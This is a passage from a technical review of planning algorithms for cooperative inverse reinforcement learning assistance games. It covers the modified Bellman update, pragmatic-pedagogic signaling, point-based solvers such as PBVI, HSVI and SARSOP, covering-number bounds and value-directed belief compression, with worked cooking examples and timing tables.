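The best entry in each column is 1, so the plan's α-vector is (1, 1). The same plan achieved only 0.9 and 0.7 with the noisy human in the first section. Its values are higher here because the human chooses her opening with the assistant's response in mind, instead of following habits fixed in advance.

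The human need not be rational for this to work. The planner only needs her probability of taking each action as a function of its Q-values:

α_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ · Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | Q_H) · Q_H(s, aᴴ, σ; θ)

For a Boltzmann-rational human, πᴴ is proportional to exp(β · Q_H). In the cooking example, both entries fall from 1 to about 0.96 at β = 5 and to about 0.17 at β = 1, because she can make a mistake at either step. The update also works for a human who usually takes the best action and occasionally a random one.

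The full algorithm is ordinary value iteration with the new update inside it:

1. Start at the horizon with trivial plans, which do nothing further.
2. Go back one step and form every plan that combines an assistant action with a choice of stored plan for each human action.
3. For each of these plans, each world state and each θ, compute the human's Q-values and then the plan's α-vector entry.
4. Discard every plan that is not the best at any belief.
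5. Repeat from step 2 until the start of the game, then choose the plan with the highest value under the prior.

Beliefs matter only in the last two steps. In a game with chance events, a plan would also have to branch on the new world state, which the assistant can see. The cooking game has no chance events, so a plan only has to branch on the human's action.

### Why the optimum survives

The proof by Malik and colleagues is brief. The maximum always keeps the human's best action, so the update never prunes away the best joint behaviour. It helps to see why the planner can maximise for each θ separately. Under a decision rule δ, the expected future value of the assistant's plan is

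Σ b(θ) · Q_H(s, δ(θ), σ; θ)

where the sum runs over Θ. Each term depends only on what the rule prescribes for that one θ. The best rule therefore picks the best action for each candidate on its own, and the same rule is best whatever the belief. With four actions and six recipes, the planner compares 6 × 4 = 24 values instead of 4⁶ = 4,096 rules. Any other rule would give an α-vector that is no higher in any entry, so the planner can safely ignore it.

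This argument doesn't hold for a noisy human. Suppose she has two actions worth 1 and 0, and β = 5. She takes the better one 99.3% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.993. If the assistant improves its response to the worse action so that it is worth 0.5, she takes that action more often, and the expected reward drops to 0.962. Because a better continuation can make the whole plan worse, Step 4 may discard a continuation that is poor in itself but would have made her more likely to take the better action. The noisy version of the algorithm is still a sensible planner, but the proof of optimality covers only the version with the maximum.

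The same separation works in a wider class of games. Xie, Dibangoye and Buffet (2020), in *Optimally Solving Two-Agent Decentralized POMDPs Under One-Sided Information Sharing*, study teams in which one player sees everything the other sees and does, but may be unsure about the state of the world. This covers a human who makes private observations, the case in which the number of the coordinator's decision rules grew over time. Xie and colleagues prove that she can act on her own belief about the state, while her partner tracks a probability distribution over the beliefs she might hold. In their fastest method, the planner fixes the partner's action and then chooses her best action for each of her possible beliefs separately, much as Malik and colleagues do for each θ. The two approaches coincide when the players' observations together reveal the state.

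That method found an optimal ten-step policy for "tiger", a small standard test problem, in 2.3 seconds. To do so, it had to store the last seven steps of the partner's history. When it stored only one or two, its lower bound on the optimal value exceeded its upper bound, which is impossible for valid bounds.

A planner can still choose decision rules one player at a time even when each player sees things the other doesn't. Peralez, Delage and colleagues show in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* that this reduces the complexity of a single update from doubly exponential to polynomial, but lengthens the planning horizon.

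### What the update saves

In the cooking game with two recipes, the coordinator has 64⁵ (about 1.07 billion) candidate two-step plans before pruning. With the modified update, the planner chooses only the assistant's actions, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 candidates. Adding recipes makes each α-vector longer but doesn't change this number.

Malik and colleagues state that the modified update reduces the time and memory needed for a single step of value iteration by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|, which is 16 for two recipes and 4,096 for six. This factor assumes that both methods have stored the same number of shorter plans. With two recipes and ten plans left from the previous step, the coordinator generates 640,000 candidates and the modified update generates 40,000. Without pruning, the reduction compounds across steps, so the ratio for two-step plans is about a million.

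The number of plans still grows exponentially with the number of human actions, because a plan needs a continuation for each action. The cooking game has 4.4 trillion three-step plans, as many as if the human's policy had been fixed in advance. No exact method can be efficient on every game unless P = NP, because the one-round games in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* are hard even though the human's best response is easy to compute.

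Malik and colleagues also ran exact value iteration with the modified update on the two-ingredient games from the previous section.

| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.448 s | 0.071 s |
| 3 | 394.5 s | 0.111 s |
| 4 | out of memory (16 GB) | 0.158 s |
| 5 | out of memory (16 GB) | 0.219 s |
| 6 | out of memory (16 GB) | 0.307 s |

The modified update was about 60 times faster with two recipes and about 3,500 times faster with three. Its running time rose a little more than fourfold as the number of recipes tripled, so it nearly removes the number of reward parameters as an obstacle in these games.

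With a third ingredient, however, the modified solver took five seconds, 16 times longer than its slowest run with two ingredients, and the standard solver failed to finish within two hours. Run time rises so sharply because a third ingredient gives each player a fourth action, which increases the number of unpruned two-step plans from 81 to 1,024 and of three-step plans from 1.6 million to 4.4 trillion.

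These timings are from 2018 and cover only very small games. Malik and colleagues wanted to vary the number of steps in a test with human participants, but they could solve longer games only approximately, so they kept every game at two steps. They also built the update into two approximate solvers, one point-based and one that uses tree search. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac wrote in 2026 that, despite the exponential gain, planning over beliefs is still too slow for an assistant to do while working with someone.

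### Waiting as a signal

Faster solvers made it possible to examine optimal play. In the solution Malik and colleagues describe for the soup-and-sandwich example, the assistant starts with meat. The human then adds tomatoes, which no sandwich contains, if she wants soup, and waits if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would waste a move if she were alone, but the assistant knows she would have added tomatoes for soup, so it concludes that she wants a sandwich.

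They compared the jointly optimal pair with an IRL pair. In the IRL pair, the human described earlier ignores the assistant and picks at random among suitable ingredients, and the assistant plays its best response to her. Several recipes share ingredients, so the assistant is often unsure which recipe she wants after her first move. In games with three ingredients and varying numbers of recipes, the jointly optimal pair always made the right meal, while the IRL pair failed up to half the time.

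The comparison changes both players at once, so it can't separate the effect of a more informative human from that of an assistant that understands her better. It also assumes that each player knows the other's policy, which matters here because the signal is partly arbitrary. Malik and colleagues say the human waits because adding an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the assistant. But the table above shows that in the two-step game, bread works just as well as a signal for the sandwich. Both conventions succeed every time, so their α-vectors are identical and give the solver no basis for choosing between them.

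### An earlier method and its several equilibria

A year before, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, had computed similar behaviour in another way. They took their starting point from a cognitive model of teaching, in which a teacher chooses examples with the learner's interpretation in mind and the learner knows this. In their version of the game, the human sees the assistant's action before she chooses her own. She is Boltzmann-rational, and the assistant uses her policy as the likelihood in Bayes' rule:

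πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) · b(θ)

These equations are circular. The value Q of an action depends on how the assistant will behave afterwards, which depends on its new belief b′. That belief depends on the human's policy, which depends on Q. A solution is a fixed point, where the human's policy and the assistant's interpretation of it are consistent with each other. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the game and solve for a fixed point at each update, using a finite grid of beliefs.

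Malik and colleagues avoid the circularity because their plans state in advance how the assistant will respond to each human action, so the human's values depend on the plan and not on a belief. In effect, each possible v is one way to interpret her, and the planner tries them all. This exhaustive search accounts for the remaining exponent, but with a rational human it also finds the best convention rather than just a consistent one. Malik and colleagues point out that the earlier method works only for Boltzmann-rational humans, and that its grid of beliefs has no optimality guarantee and scales less well than their approximate solvers.

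Fisac and colleagues tested their solution in another cooking game, where the human wants soup but the assistant initially believes she wants salad. At one point she waits instead of adding spinach. A literal assistant continues to believe she wants salad, but a pragmatic one reasons that she would have added spinach for a salad and switches to soup. Her actions are the same in both cases, so the example isolates the effect of how the assistant interprets them.

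They also solved games with four recipes, in which the assistant began with a uniform belief. The table shows how often the players made the right meal.

| Human | IRL pair | Pragmatic-pedagogic pair |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| Boltzmann, β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| Boltzmann, β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Rational | 71% | 100% |

Picking a recipe at random and making it without error would succeed 25% of the time. At β = 1, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair does only a little better than that, and the IRL pair does slightly worse. The pragmatic-pedagogic pair's advantage over the IRL pair is largest at β = 5, where the human is accurate enough for her signals to be reliable. In all of these results, the human is simulated and the assistant has a correct model of her.

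There can be more than one fixed point. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a human who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. The natural convention is that each button stands for the object of its own colour, but the reverse is equally consistent, because if the assistant fetches the blue object when she presses red, she should press red when she wants blue. If she is equally likely to want either object, the right one is worth 1, and β = 2, the players succeed 88% of the time under either convention. As in the cooking game, they can also get stuck at a worse fixed point, where the assistant always fetches the red object, the human presses a button at random, and they succeed half the time.

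An exhaustive search over plans would reject the third option because a plan that responds to the buttons is worth more, but it can't choose between the first two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set this problem aside in 2016, noting that finding an optimal pair of policies doesn't by itself solve the game, since the players still have to coordinate on one. Fisac and colleagues suggest that people usually settle on the most salient convention and that robots will need to account for this, which neither planning method does.

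### What the human has to know

The human's Q-value depends on the assistant's whole plan σ. To choose as the update predicts, she must know how the assistant would respond to every action she could take, including those she never will. The rules of a CIRL game don't give her this knowledge. She knows the prior and sees every move, but she can reconstruct the plan only if she also knows how the assistant computes it and breaks ties.

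Ties between equally valued plans can do damage if the human makes a mistake. Suppose a plan treats waiting as the signal for a sandwich. A rational human who knows the plan never starts with bread, so the assistant's response to bread doesn't affect the plan's value, and the solver may choose any response, including adding a tomato. A person who starts with bread because it seems the obvious first step in making a sandwich would then not get her meal.

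The noisy version of the update reduces this risk. It gives every human action some probability, so the response to each action affects the plan's value. At β = 5, when she wants a sandwich, a plan that responds correctly to only one of the two sandwich signals is worth about 0.96, and one that responds correctly to both is worth about 0.97. The planner therefore selects the plan that accepts either signal over the other, although the two would be worth the same if she were modeled as perfectly rational.

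But a noisy human still knows the plan. She makes a mistake less often the more reward it would lose, whereas someone who has misunderstood the convention may confidently make a mistake that loses a lot of reward. Fisac and colleagues face a similar difficulty because they assume that the human can compute the assistant's belief or infer it from what the assistant does, and they treat her errors in doing so as noise.

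In a pilot study that Malik and colleagues describe as very preliminary, twelve people played the two-step cooking game with a robot that used the jointly optimal policy and with one that used the IRL policy. The experimenters told them which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer" that would only watch, so the participants had at least a rough idea of each robot's plan. Over all games, the student did only marginally better (p = 0.08). The two did about equally well with two, three or four recipes, and the student did significantly better with five. Each person played the five-recipe game only once with each robot, so that result comes from twelve games per robot. Ten of the twelve participants preferred the student.

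Many participants said afterwards that they had behaved similarly with both robots. One had picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible, whichever robot she was working with. Some people may therefore signal without being asked, which would help a planner that relies on signaling. However, ten of the twelve participants had a technical background, and Malik and colleagues suspect that the short game made teaching easier than in a longer task.

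## Point-based value methods

Exact value iteration keeps every plan that is best at some belief, even if the assistant will never hold that belief. Point-based methods choose a finite set of beliefs and keep only the best plan they find for each. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun introduced the standard example, PBVI, in *Point-based value iteration* (2003). They designed it for ordinary POMDPs, so it applies directly to an assistant that faces a fixed human policy, but adapting it to a human who responds to the assistant's plan is harder.

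### One α-vector per belief

PBVI alternates between improving values and adding beliefs:

1. Start with a set B that contains only the prior.
2. For each belief in B, find the best plan that is one step longer than the stored plans, and store its α-vector. This step is the backup.
3. Repeat step 2 until the plans reach the horizon, or until discounting makes further steps negligible.
4. Simulate one step forward from each belief in B and add some of the resulting beliefs to B.
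5. Return to step 2, and stop when time runs out or the values are good enough.

Let Γ be the set of stored α-vectors. For every assistant action aᴿ, human action aᴴ and vector α in Γ, the backup computes

g(s, θ) = Σ P(s′, aᴴ | s, θ, aᴿ) · α(s′, θ)

where the sum runs over next states s′. This is the value of continuing with α after the human takes aᴴ, multiplied by the probability that she takes it. At a belief b, the planner picks the best g for each human action separately and adds them up:

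α_b(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ · Σ g*(s, θ), where g* is the g with the highest Σ b(s, θ) · g(s, θ)

The first sum runs over the human's actions. The planner does this for each assistant action and keeps the vector with the highest value at b.

The two-step cooking game shows how the choice of b matters. The noisy human from the first section chooses a tomato first with probability 0.7 if she wants soup and 0.1 if she wants a sandwich. The assistant starts with meat, and the planner compares two options for the second move. The last two columns give the value of g when the assistant's probability that she wants soup is 0.5 and 0.9.

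| Human's first action | Assistant's second action | g if sandwich | g if soup | At 0.5 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | Tomato | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Tomato | Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bread | Tomato | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Bread | Wait | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

At a belief of 0.5, the best response to bread is to wait, so the backup produces the vector (0.9, 0.7), which is worth 0.8. At a belief of 0.9, the best response to either action is a tomato, so the backup produces (0, 1), which is worth 0.9. If B contained only 0.5, the planner would never find the second vector. It could still use the first vector at 0.9, because an α-vector gives a value at every belief, but that value would be only 0.72.

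One round of backups takes time proportional to

|S|² · |A| · |Z| · |Γ| + |S| · |A| · |Z| · |Γ| · |B|

where |S| counts full states, including θ. The first term is the cost of computing the g vectors and the second is the cost of choosing among them at each belief. An exact update takes time proportional to |S|² · |A| · |Γ|^|Z|. With ten stored vectors, four assistant actions and four human actions, the exact update builds 40,000 candidate vectors. PBVI computes 160 g vectors and stores at most one new α-vector per belief. The number of stored vectors therefore stays constant as the horizon grows, unless the planner adds beliefs.

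### Choosing the beliefs

In step 4, the 2003 version of PBVI simulates one observation for each action from every belief in B. It keeps the new belief farthest from those already in B, using the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities). In the cooking game, a tomato moves the belief in soup from 0.5 to 0.875 and bread moves it to 0.25. The distances from the prior are 0.75 and 0.5, so if the simulation produces both beliefs, PBVI adds 0.875.

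Pineau and colleagues tested the method on Tag, a game in which a robot searches a grid for a moving opponent. Tag has 870 states, about ten times as many as most POMDPs researchers had previously tried to solve. Pineau and colleagues estimate that a single exact update could produce more than 10²⁰ α-vectors. They compared four ways of adding beliefs. On the smaller test problems, drawing beliefs at random from the whole space did worse than the other three, which did about equally well. On Tag, choosing the farthest belief was clearly best.

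A longer account of the method, *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2011), adds a rule that also accounts for how likely the new belief is and how wrong its estimated value could be. This rule did best in the paper's tests. The paper also recommends starting from values that are certainly too low, such as the value of receiving the minimum reward at every step forever. PBVI's estimates then never exceed the true optimum and never get worse as the planner adds beliefs.

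### The CIRL version

In their adaptation of PBVI, Malik and colleagues replace the fixed human policy with one computed from the human's Q-values, as in the modified Bellman update. They gave the standard and adapted versions one hour each on the cooking game. With three or four ingredients, both reached the maximum value of 0.9025, which is 0.95², the value of certain success two steps later if γ = 0.95. With five ingredients, standard PBVI scored 0, while the adapted version reached the maximum with five, six and seven.

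In a separate test with four recipes, the adapted PBVI reached a value of 0.67875 and standard PBVI reached 0.45125. At the same discount factor, these values correspond to making the right meal about 75% and 50% of the time. The experiment shows that the adaptation can handle more human actions than standard PBVI, but all these games are short and the human is simulated.

In an ordinary POMDP, PBVI can choose a continuation for each observation separately because the probability of one observation doesn't depend on what the agent would do after another. In CIRL, the observations are the human's actions, and the probability of one action can depend on how the assistant would respond to another. For example, she may add bread because the assistant would respond badly if she added meat. The planner therefore can't compute how likely she is to add bread until it has chosen a continuation for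 every action she could take.

The backup formula that Malik and colleagues give for PBVI still picks a continuation for each action separately, and it computes the person's choice from a single α-vector. Taken literally, the formula can count the same reward twice. Suppose a person wants one slice of bread with one slice of meat. She adds one of them, and then the assistant adds something. Whichever she adds, the assistant can add the other, so the game is worth 1.

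- To evaluate bread, the formula uses the continuation "add meat". If the assistant were going to add meat whatever she did, she would certainly choose bread, so this term contributes 1.
- To evaluate meat, it uses the continuation "add bread". If the assistant were going to add bread whatever she did, she would certainly choose meat, so this term also contributes 1.

The total is 2, because the formula has given probability 1 to each of two actions when she can take only one.

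The published pseudocode instead loops over the stored α-vectors one at a time. It computes the human's Q-values from the plan v(aᴴ) that follows each of her actions, but it never defines v. One possible definition uses the current α-vector after every human action. This avoids double counting, but the resulting plans don't depend on what she has just done. In the earlier game with red and blue buttons, an assistant following such a plan would fetch the same object whichever button she pressed.

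Good scores on small cooking games don't show whether a program has this fault. In the two-step game with soup and sandwich, the assistant can add meat and then bread whatever the human does. The human can add two tomatoes if she wants soup, or add bread and wait if she wants a sandwich, and the two succeed every time.

### Choosing the continuations together

A correct backup has to choose all the continuations at once. If the human is rational, the quantity to maximise at belief b in state s is

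Σ b(θ) · max Q_H(s, aᴴ, σ; θ)

where the sum runs over Θ and the maximum is over her actions. The planner can try every way of assigning a stored vector to each human action, which makes |Γ|^|Aᴴ| combinations for each assistant action. With ten vectors and four human actions, that is 10,000 combinations per belief. The planner still saves memory by keeping only one vector per belief, but the backup no longer takes polynomial time.

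Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute even a single exact backup at a single belief for every game. In the earlier example with the bell and the three kits, if the planner has stored one α-vector for each kit, a backup at the prior means choosing the best kit for each signal. In general, this is the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard.

Another option is to run standard PBVI on the coordinator's POMDP. Each decision rule fixes what the human does, so the planner can again choose continuations separately. But with four human actions and ten recipes, it has to consider more than a million decision rules. Choosing the continuations together, with the same four actions and ten stored vectors, means considering 10,000 combinations, regardless of the number of recipes. This approach therefore suits games with many reward parameters and few human actions.

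Malik and colleagues claim the same error bound for their version as for standard PBVI. Their proof adds a stored α-vector to the game's state and keeps it fixed, so each update becomes the backup of an ordinary POMDP. Since the state contains only one such vector, the proof covers an assistant that continues in the same way whichever action the human takes, but not one that responds to the human's actions.

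If the human is rational, the bound still holds for a planner that searches all the combinations, because its backups give the same values as standard PBVI on the coordinator's POMDP, where the original theorem applies.

If the human is noisy, the standard argument fails because it requires errors in the stored values to shrink by a factor of γ at every step. Suppose β = 5 and her two actions are worth 1 and 0.5, so the expected value is 0.962. If the stored values are 1.1 and 0.4, each wrong by 0.1, the planner computes 1.079. The error has grown to 0.117, and a discount factor of 0.95 reduces it only to 0.112, which is still more than 0.1.

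### How much the error bound guarantees

The bound limits the gap between PBVI's value and the true optimum for the same horizon, at whichever belief the gap is largest:

error ≤ (R_max − R_min) · ε_B / (1 − γ)²

Here ε_B is the largest L1 distance from any belief to the nearest belief in B. Pineau and colleagues prove the bound in two steps.

1. Let b′ be the belief where one backup makes its worst error, b the nearest belief in B, α the vector stored for b, and α′ the vector that would have been best at b′. The error is at most (α′ − α) · b′. Since α is at least as good as α′ at b, this is no more than (α′ − α) · (b′ − b). No two plans can differ in value by more than (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ), so the error from one backup is at most that amount times ε_B.
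2. Each later backup discounts the earlier error by γ and adds a new one of at most the same size. Summing the series gives another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

The guarantee is weak unless B is very dense. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.95 and ε_B = 0.1, the bound on the error is 0.1/0.0025 = 40. This rules out nothing, because no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. With these rewards, the bound is informative only when ε_B is below 1 − γ (here 0.05). To guarantee an error of at most 1, the planner would need ε_B to be at most 0.0025.

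A regular grid can't provide this density when there are many candidate reward parameters. Rounding every probability to a multiple of 0.1 gives 3,003 beliefs for six candidates and about 20 million for twenty. These grids are still coarse. A uniform belief over twenty candidates gives 0.05 to each, but the nearest grid points give 0.1 to ten of them and 0 to the others. Each of these points is at a distance of 1 from the uniform belief, and the largest possible distance between two beliefs is 2. With six candidates, the largest distance from any belief to its nearest grid point is 0.3. Reducing that distance to 0.1 requires rounding to multiples of 1/30 for six candidates, which takes 324,632 grid points, and to multiples of 0.01 for twenty, which takes more than 10²¹.

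### Reachable beliefs

PBVI often does much better than the bound suggests because most of these beliefs never occur. In *A Survey of Point-Based POMDP Solvers*, Shani, Pineau and Kaplow object to regular grids because the planner spends effort on beliefs that no sequence of actions and observations can produce. The bound still holds if ε_B measures only the distance from reachable beliefs to B.

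This makes a large difference when the human follows a deterministic policy, because six candidates then lead to at most 63 reachable beliefs. If B contains all of them, ε_B is zero and the bound guarantees an exact solution. With twenty candidates, there can be about a million reachable beliefs, still far fewer than the grid needs. A noisy human can produce an unlimited number of beliefs, but many may be close enough together for one point to represent them.

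Hsu, Lee and Rong prove in *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?* (2007) that a planner can approximate the optimal value of the starting belief in time polynomial in the covering number of the reachable beliefs. The δ-covering number of a set of beliefs, C(δ), is the smallest number of points such that every belief in the set is within distance δ of one of them.

Their algorithm searches forward from the starting belief. Whenever it comes within δ of a belief it has already evaluated at the same depth, it reuses that value instead of searching further. Discounting limits how deep the search has to go, and the covering number limits how many beliefs it evaluates at each depth. To be sure of an error of at most ε, with rewards of at most R_max, it needs time proportional to

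C( (1 − γ)²ε / (4γR_max) )² · log_γ( (1 − γ)ε / (2R_max) )

if the numbers of states, actions and observations stay constant. This guarantee is also demanding in practice. With R_max = 1, γ = 0.95 and ε = 1, the search goes 72 steps deep and the radius in the covering number is about 0.0007. The result is more useful for comparing problems than for predicting running times. *Covering Number as a Complexity Measure for POMDP Planning and Learning* reports that, on several small test problems, the covering number was a far better measure of difficulty than the number of states.

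The planner could save more computation if it needed to cover only the beliefs that arise under an optimal policy. Hsu and colleagues show that, given a suitable set of points covering these beliefs, it can compute a good approximation in polynomial time. If it is not given such a set, the problem is NP-hard even when a small one exists, so the difficulty lies in finding the relevant beliefs.

### Separating what the assistant can see

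In a CIRL game, only the reward parameter θ is hidden. A general POMDP solver that ignores this stores a probability for every combination of world state and θ. The two-step cooking game with three ingredients has 35 world states, one for each possible combination of up to four units. With six recipes as the possible values of θ, each belief and each α-vector would have 210 entries.

Mixed-observability methods, such as the one Ong and colleagues published in 2010, separate the visible and hidden parts of the state. In CIRL, they keep a separate set of α-vectors for each world state. Each vector has one entry per reward parameter, so vectors in the cooking game have six entries. The g vectors also take less computation because θ never changes. The entry for soup depends only on the stored entries for soup, so the planner doesn't have to sum over the other recipes.

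Hsu and colleagues calculate how much visible variables reduce the covering number. Applied to a CIRL game, their result gives an upper limit of

|S| · (|Θ| / δ)^|Θ|

where |S| now counts only world states. If the world state were hidden too, |S| · |Θ| would replace |Θ| both in the fraction and in the exponent. The number of world states therefore only multiplies the limit, but the number of reward parameters is still in the exponent. For six parameters and δ = 0.1, the limit is almost 47 billion per world state. This is a crude upper limit, since a grid of 324,632 points achieves nearly the same distance.

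Tag shows the effect of visible variables in practice. Its reachable beliefs have at least 860 dimensions, almost as many as there are states. Because the robot always observes its own position, these beliefs behave more like a collection of 29-dimensional spaces, with one dimension for each square where the opponent might be. Tag is therefore easier than the full number of dimensions would suggest, and two years after PBVI, another point-based algorithm solved it approximately in less than a minute.

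Malik and colleagues point out that mixed observability is compatible with their update, since mixed observability shortens the vectors and the update removes the human's decision rules from the search. They did not combine the two in their experiments.

### Perseus, HSVI and SARSOP

Later solvers differ from PBVI mainly in which beliefs they choose and in what order they back them up. Malik and colleagues tested only PBVI among the point-based solvers, but they argue that their update would be easy to add to others, such as SARSOP.

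*Perseus* (Spaan and Vlassis) first collects a large set of beliefs by simulating random actions. Each round starts with a list of all these beliefs, and the algorithm picks one at random and backs it up. The new α-vector often raises the value at many other beliefs too, so the algorithm saves time by dropping those from the list and picking the next belief from the ones left. The round ends when the list is empty, which may take only a few backups.

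Collecting beliefs in advance is harder in CIRL because the human's behaviour depends on the assistant's plan. The human's waiting is informative only if she uses it as a signal, and she will do that only if the assistant responds to it. If the planner simulates her before it has found a plan that responds to signals, it may never collect the beliefs that good play would produce. The adapted PBVI reduces this problem by simulating her again with its current α-vectors each time it adds beliefs.

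HSVI (heuristic search value iteration), which Smith and Simmons introduced in 2004, keeps an upper and a lower bound on the optimal value. It searches forward from the prior, choosing the action with the highest upper bound and the observation that contributes most to the gap between the bounds. It then updates both bounds at the beliefs along that path, in reverse order. The gap at the prior is the most the current plan can lose compared with an optimal one, however sparse the set of beliefs is. If the bounds there are 0.90 and 0.92, for example, the plan loses at most 0.02.

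SARSOP (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) also uses upper and lower bounds on value. It tries to sample only beliefs that an optimal policy would reach, and it prunes an action once its upper bound falls below another action's lower bound. This is a practical response to the hardness result of Hsu and colleagues, who reported that careful sampling and pruning had cut the time to solve Tag to less than five seconds.

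Adding the modified update to HSVI or SARSOP would take more work than adding it to PBVI. Shani and colleagues explain that solvers usually store the upper bound on the value function as one number per belief, because α-vectors are poorly suited to representing a bound that must decrease over time. But the human's Q-values require a separate number for each θ, which this format doesn't provide. The planner could avoid this problem by solving the coordinator's POMDP, but it would then have to search all the decision rules again.

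When the human is noisy, a better response to her worse action can lower the value of the whole plan, as the previous section showed. If the planner overestimates the value of that response, the noisy update may therefore give an upper limit below the true value. A solver that prunes actions by comparing these limits could then discard the best action.

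## Belief compression

Point-based methods reduce the number of beliefs a planner considers, but each belief still holds one probability for every candidate reward parameter. Belief compression replaces these probabilities with a few numbers that the planner uses to choose a plan. This loses nothing if the numbers are enough to predict the reward of every plan the assistant might follow.

### When the average is enough

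Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove an exact result for games in which the human acts first and the assistant then works alone. Suppose the reward is linear in θ, so that R(s; θ) = θ · φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of features of the world state. While the assistant works alone its belief stays fixed, and its expected reward in state s is

Σ b(θ) · (θ · φ(s)) = θ̄ · φ(s), where θ̄ = Σ b(θ) · θ

The posterior mean θ̄ is the average of θ under the belief. Every plan has the same expected total reward as it would if θ were known to equal θ̄. The assistant can therefore discard the rest of its belief and solve an ordinary MDP.

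In the office-supply game, suppose the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each item when θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips otherwise. If the assistant sees two staples, its belief becomes uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. At θ = 1/6, 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each item are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so it makes 90 staples. The assistant can make this choice using only the mean instead of the full distribution over infinitely many values of θ. With ten features, it would need ten averages, however large Θ is.

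The saving depends on the form of the reward. In the cooking game, each recipe has its own pattern of successes and failures, so the reward is linear in θ only if θ is a list with a 1 for the recipe the human wants and a 0 for every other. The expected value of that list is the belief itself, so it is no shorter than the belief.

### What the average leaves out

The result fails if the assistant can still learn. Suppose one assistant is certain that θ = 0.5, and another gives probability one half each to θ = 0 and θ = 1. Both beliefs have a mean of 0.5, and both assistants should make 50 of each item if they must act now. The table gives the value of the assistant's output if the human instead goes first and makes two items of the kind she prefers.

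| Belief | Acting now | After seeing her act |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that θ = 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Half θ = 0, half θ = 1 | 50 | 90 |

The first assistant learns nothing from her action, while the second learns which item to make 90 of. If waiting for her action reduced the reward by 10, the first assistant should start at once and the second should wait. A planner that stores only the mean has to treat them alike, so it loses either 10 by making the first wait or 30 by making the second start at once.

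Also storing the belief's entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, doesn't solve the problem. A belief split evenly between θ = 0.4 and θ = 0.6 has the same mean and entropy as the split between 0 and 1. But even after the assistant learns which value is correct, its best output is worth only 54, so it should not give up 10 to wait.

Roy, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Finding Approximate POMDP Solutions Through Belief Compression*, saw a similar failure in a simulated maze with two circular corridors. One planner they tested, a heuristic, tried to reach the goal with as little entropy as possible. It could not distinguish uncertainty about which corridor the robot was in from uncertainty about the robot's position along the corridor. The robot needed to use its corridor sensor only in the first case, and the heuristic did very poorly.

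### Value-directed compression

Poupart and Boutilier, in *Value-directed Compression of POMDPs*, work out which numbers a planner has to keep. Write the belief b as a row of probabilities, one per hidden state, and the reward R as a column. Let T^(a,z) be the matrix that turns the current belief into the next one, before rescaling, when the agent takes action a and observes z. A linear compression multiplies the belief by a matrix F that has fewer columns than rows, which gives the shorter list b̃ = bF. It is lossless if there are a smaller reward vector R̃ and smaller matrices T̃^(a,z) such that

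R = F R̃

T^(a,z) F = F T̃^(a,z) for every a and z

The first equation means b̃ is enough to compute the expected immediate reward, since bR = b̃R̃. The second means b̃ is enough to compute the next compressed belief. Applying the two equations step by step gives the correct value for every policy, so the best policy for the small problem is also best for the original.

The smallest suitable F comes from a simple procedure called Krylov iteration:

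1. Make R the first column of F.
2. Multiply each column by each matrix T^(a,z).
3. Add the result as a new column unless it is a linear combination of the columns already there.
4. Stop when no multiplication produces anything new.

Applied to office supplies, the procedure identifies what the mean was missing. Suppose the human makes one item at a time, which is a paperclip with probability θ, and ignore the small value of her own items. The value of anything the assistant makes is a combination of 1 and θ. Multiplying by the probability of a paperclip gives θ and θ², so if she will act once more, the planner needs the average of θ² as well as the average of θ. This is 0.25 for the belief certain of 0.5 and 0.5 for the split between 0 and 1. The plan "make 90 of whatever she makes" is worth

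90 · (1 − 2 · average of θ + 2 · average of θ²)

which is 45 for the certain belief and 90 for the split one.

Each further action by the human adds another power of θ. With ten candidates, F can have at most ten independent columns, and it reaches ten when the human has eight actions left. With eight or more actions left, lossless linear compression is impossible, although the reward is as simple as before.

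Poupart and Boutilier point out that a POMDP with random transitions and rewards almost never has a lossless compression, so the method relies on the problem having some structure. *Exploiting Structure to Efficiently Solve Large Scale Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Poupart, 2005) reports how far the method reduced several test problems.

| Problem | Hidden states | Numbers needed for no loss | Numbers that gave a near-optimal policy |
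|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee delivery by a robot | 32 | 7 | 4 |
| Spoken dialogue with a traveller | 433 | 31 | 7 |
| Maintaining seven networked computers | 128 | 128 | 50 |

The dialogue problem is the closest of these to a CIRL game. An automated travel agent with unreliable speech recognition asks a customer questions to find out which cities they want to travel between. The customer only answers questions, though, and doesn't act in the world or try to teach the agent.

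The last column comes from lossy compressions, which satisfy the two equations only approximately. One way to find them is to fix the number of columns in F and search for the F, R̃ and T̃ that minimize the errors. A faster way is to stop Krylov iteration early and keep the columns furthest from being combinations of earlier ones. The iteration produces columns for short action sequences first, so the result tends to be more accurate about near rewards than distant ones. Poupart expects this to work well where short-sighted policies are good. An assistant that must ask several questions before it can do anything useful is a harder case.

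If ε_R and ε_T are the largest errors in the reward and transition equations, the error in the value of any policy is at most

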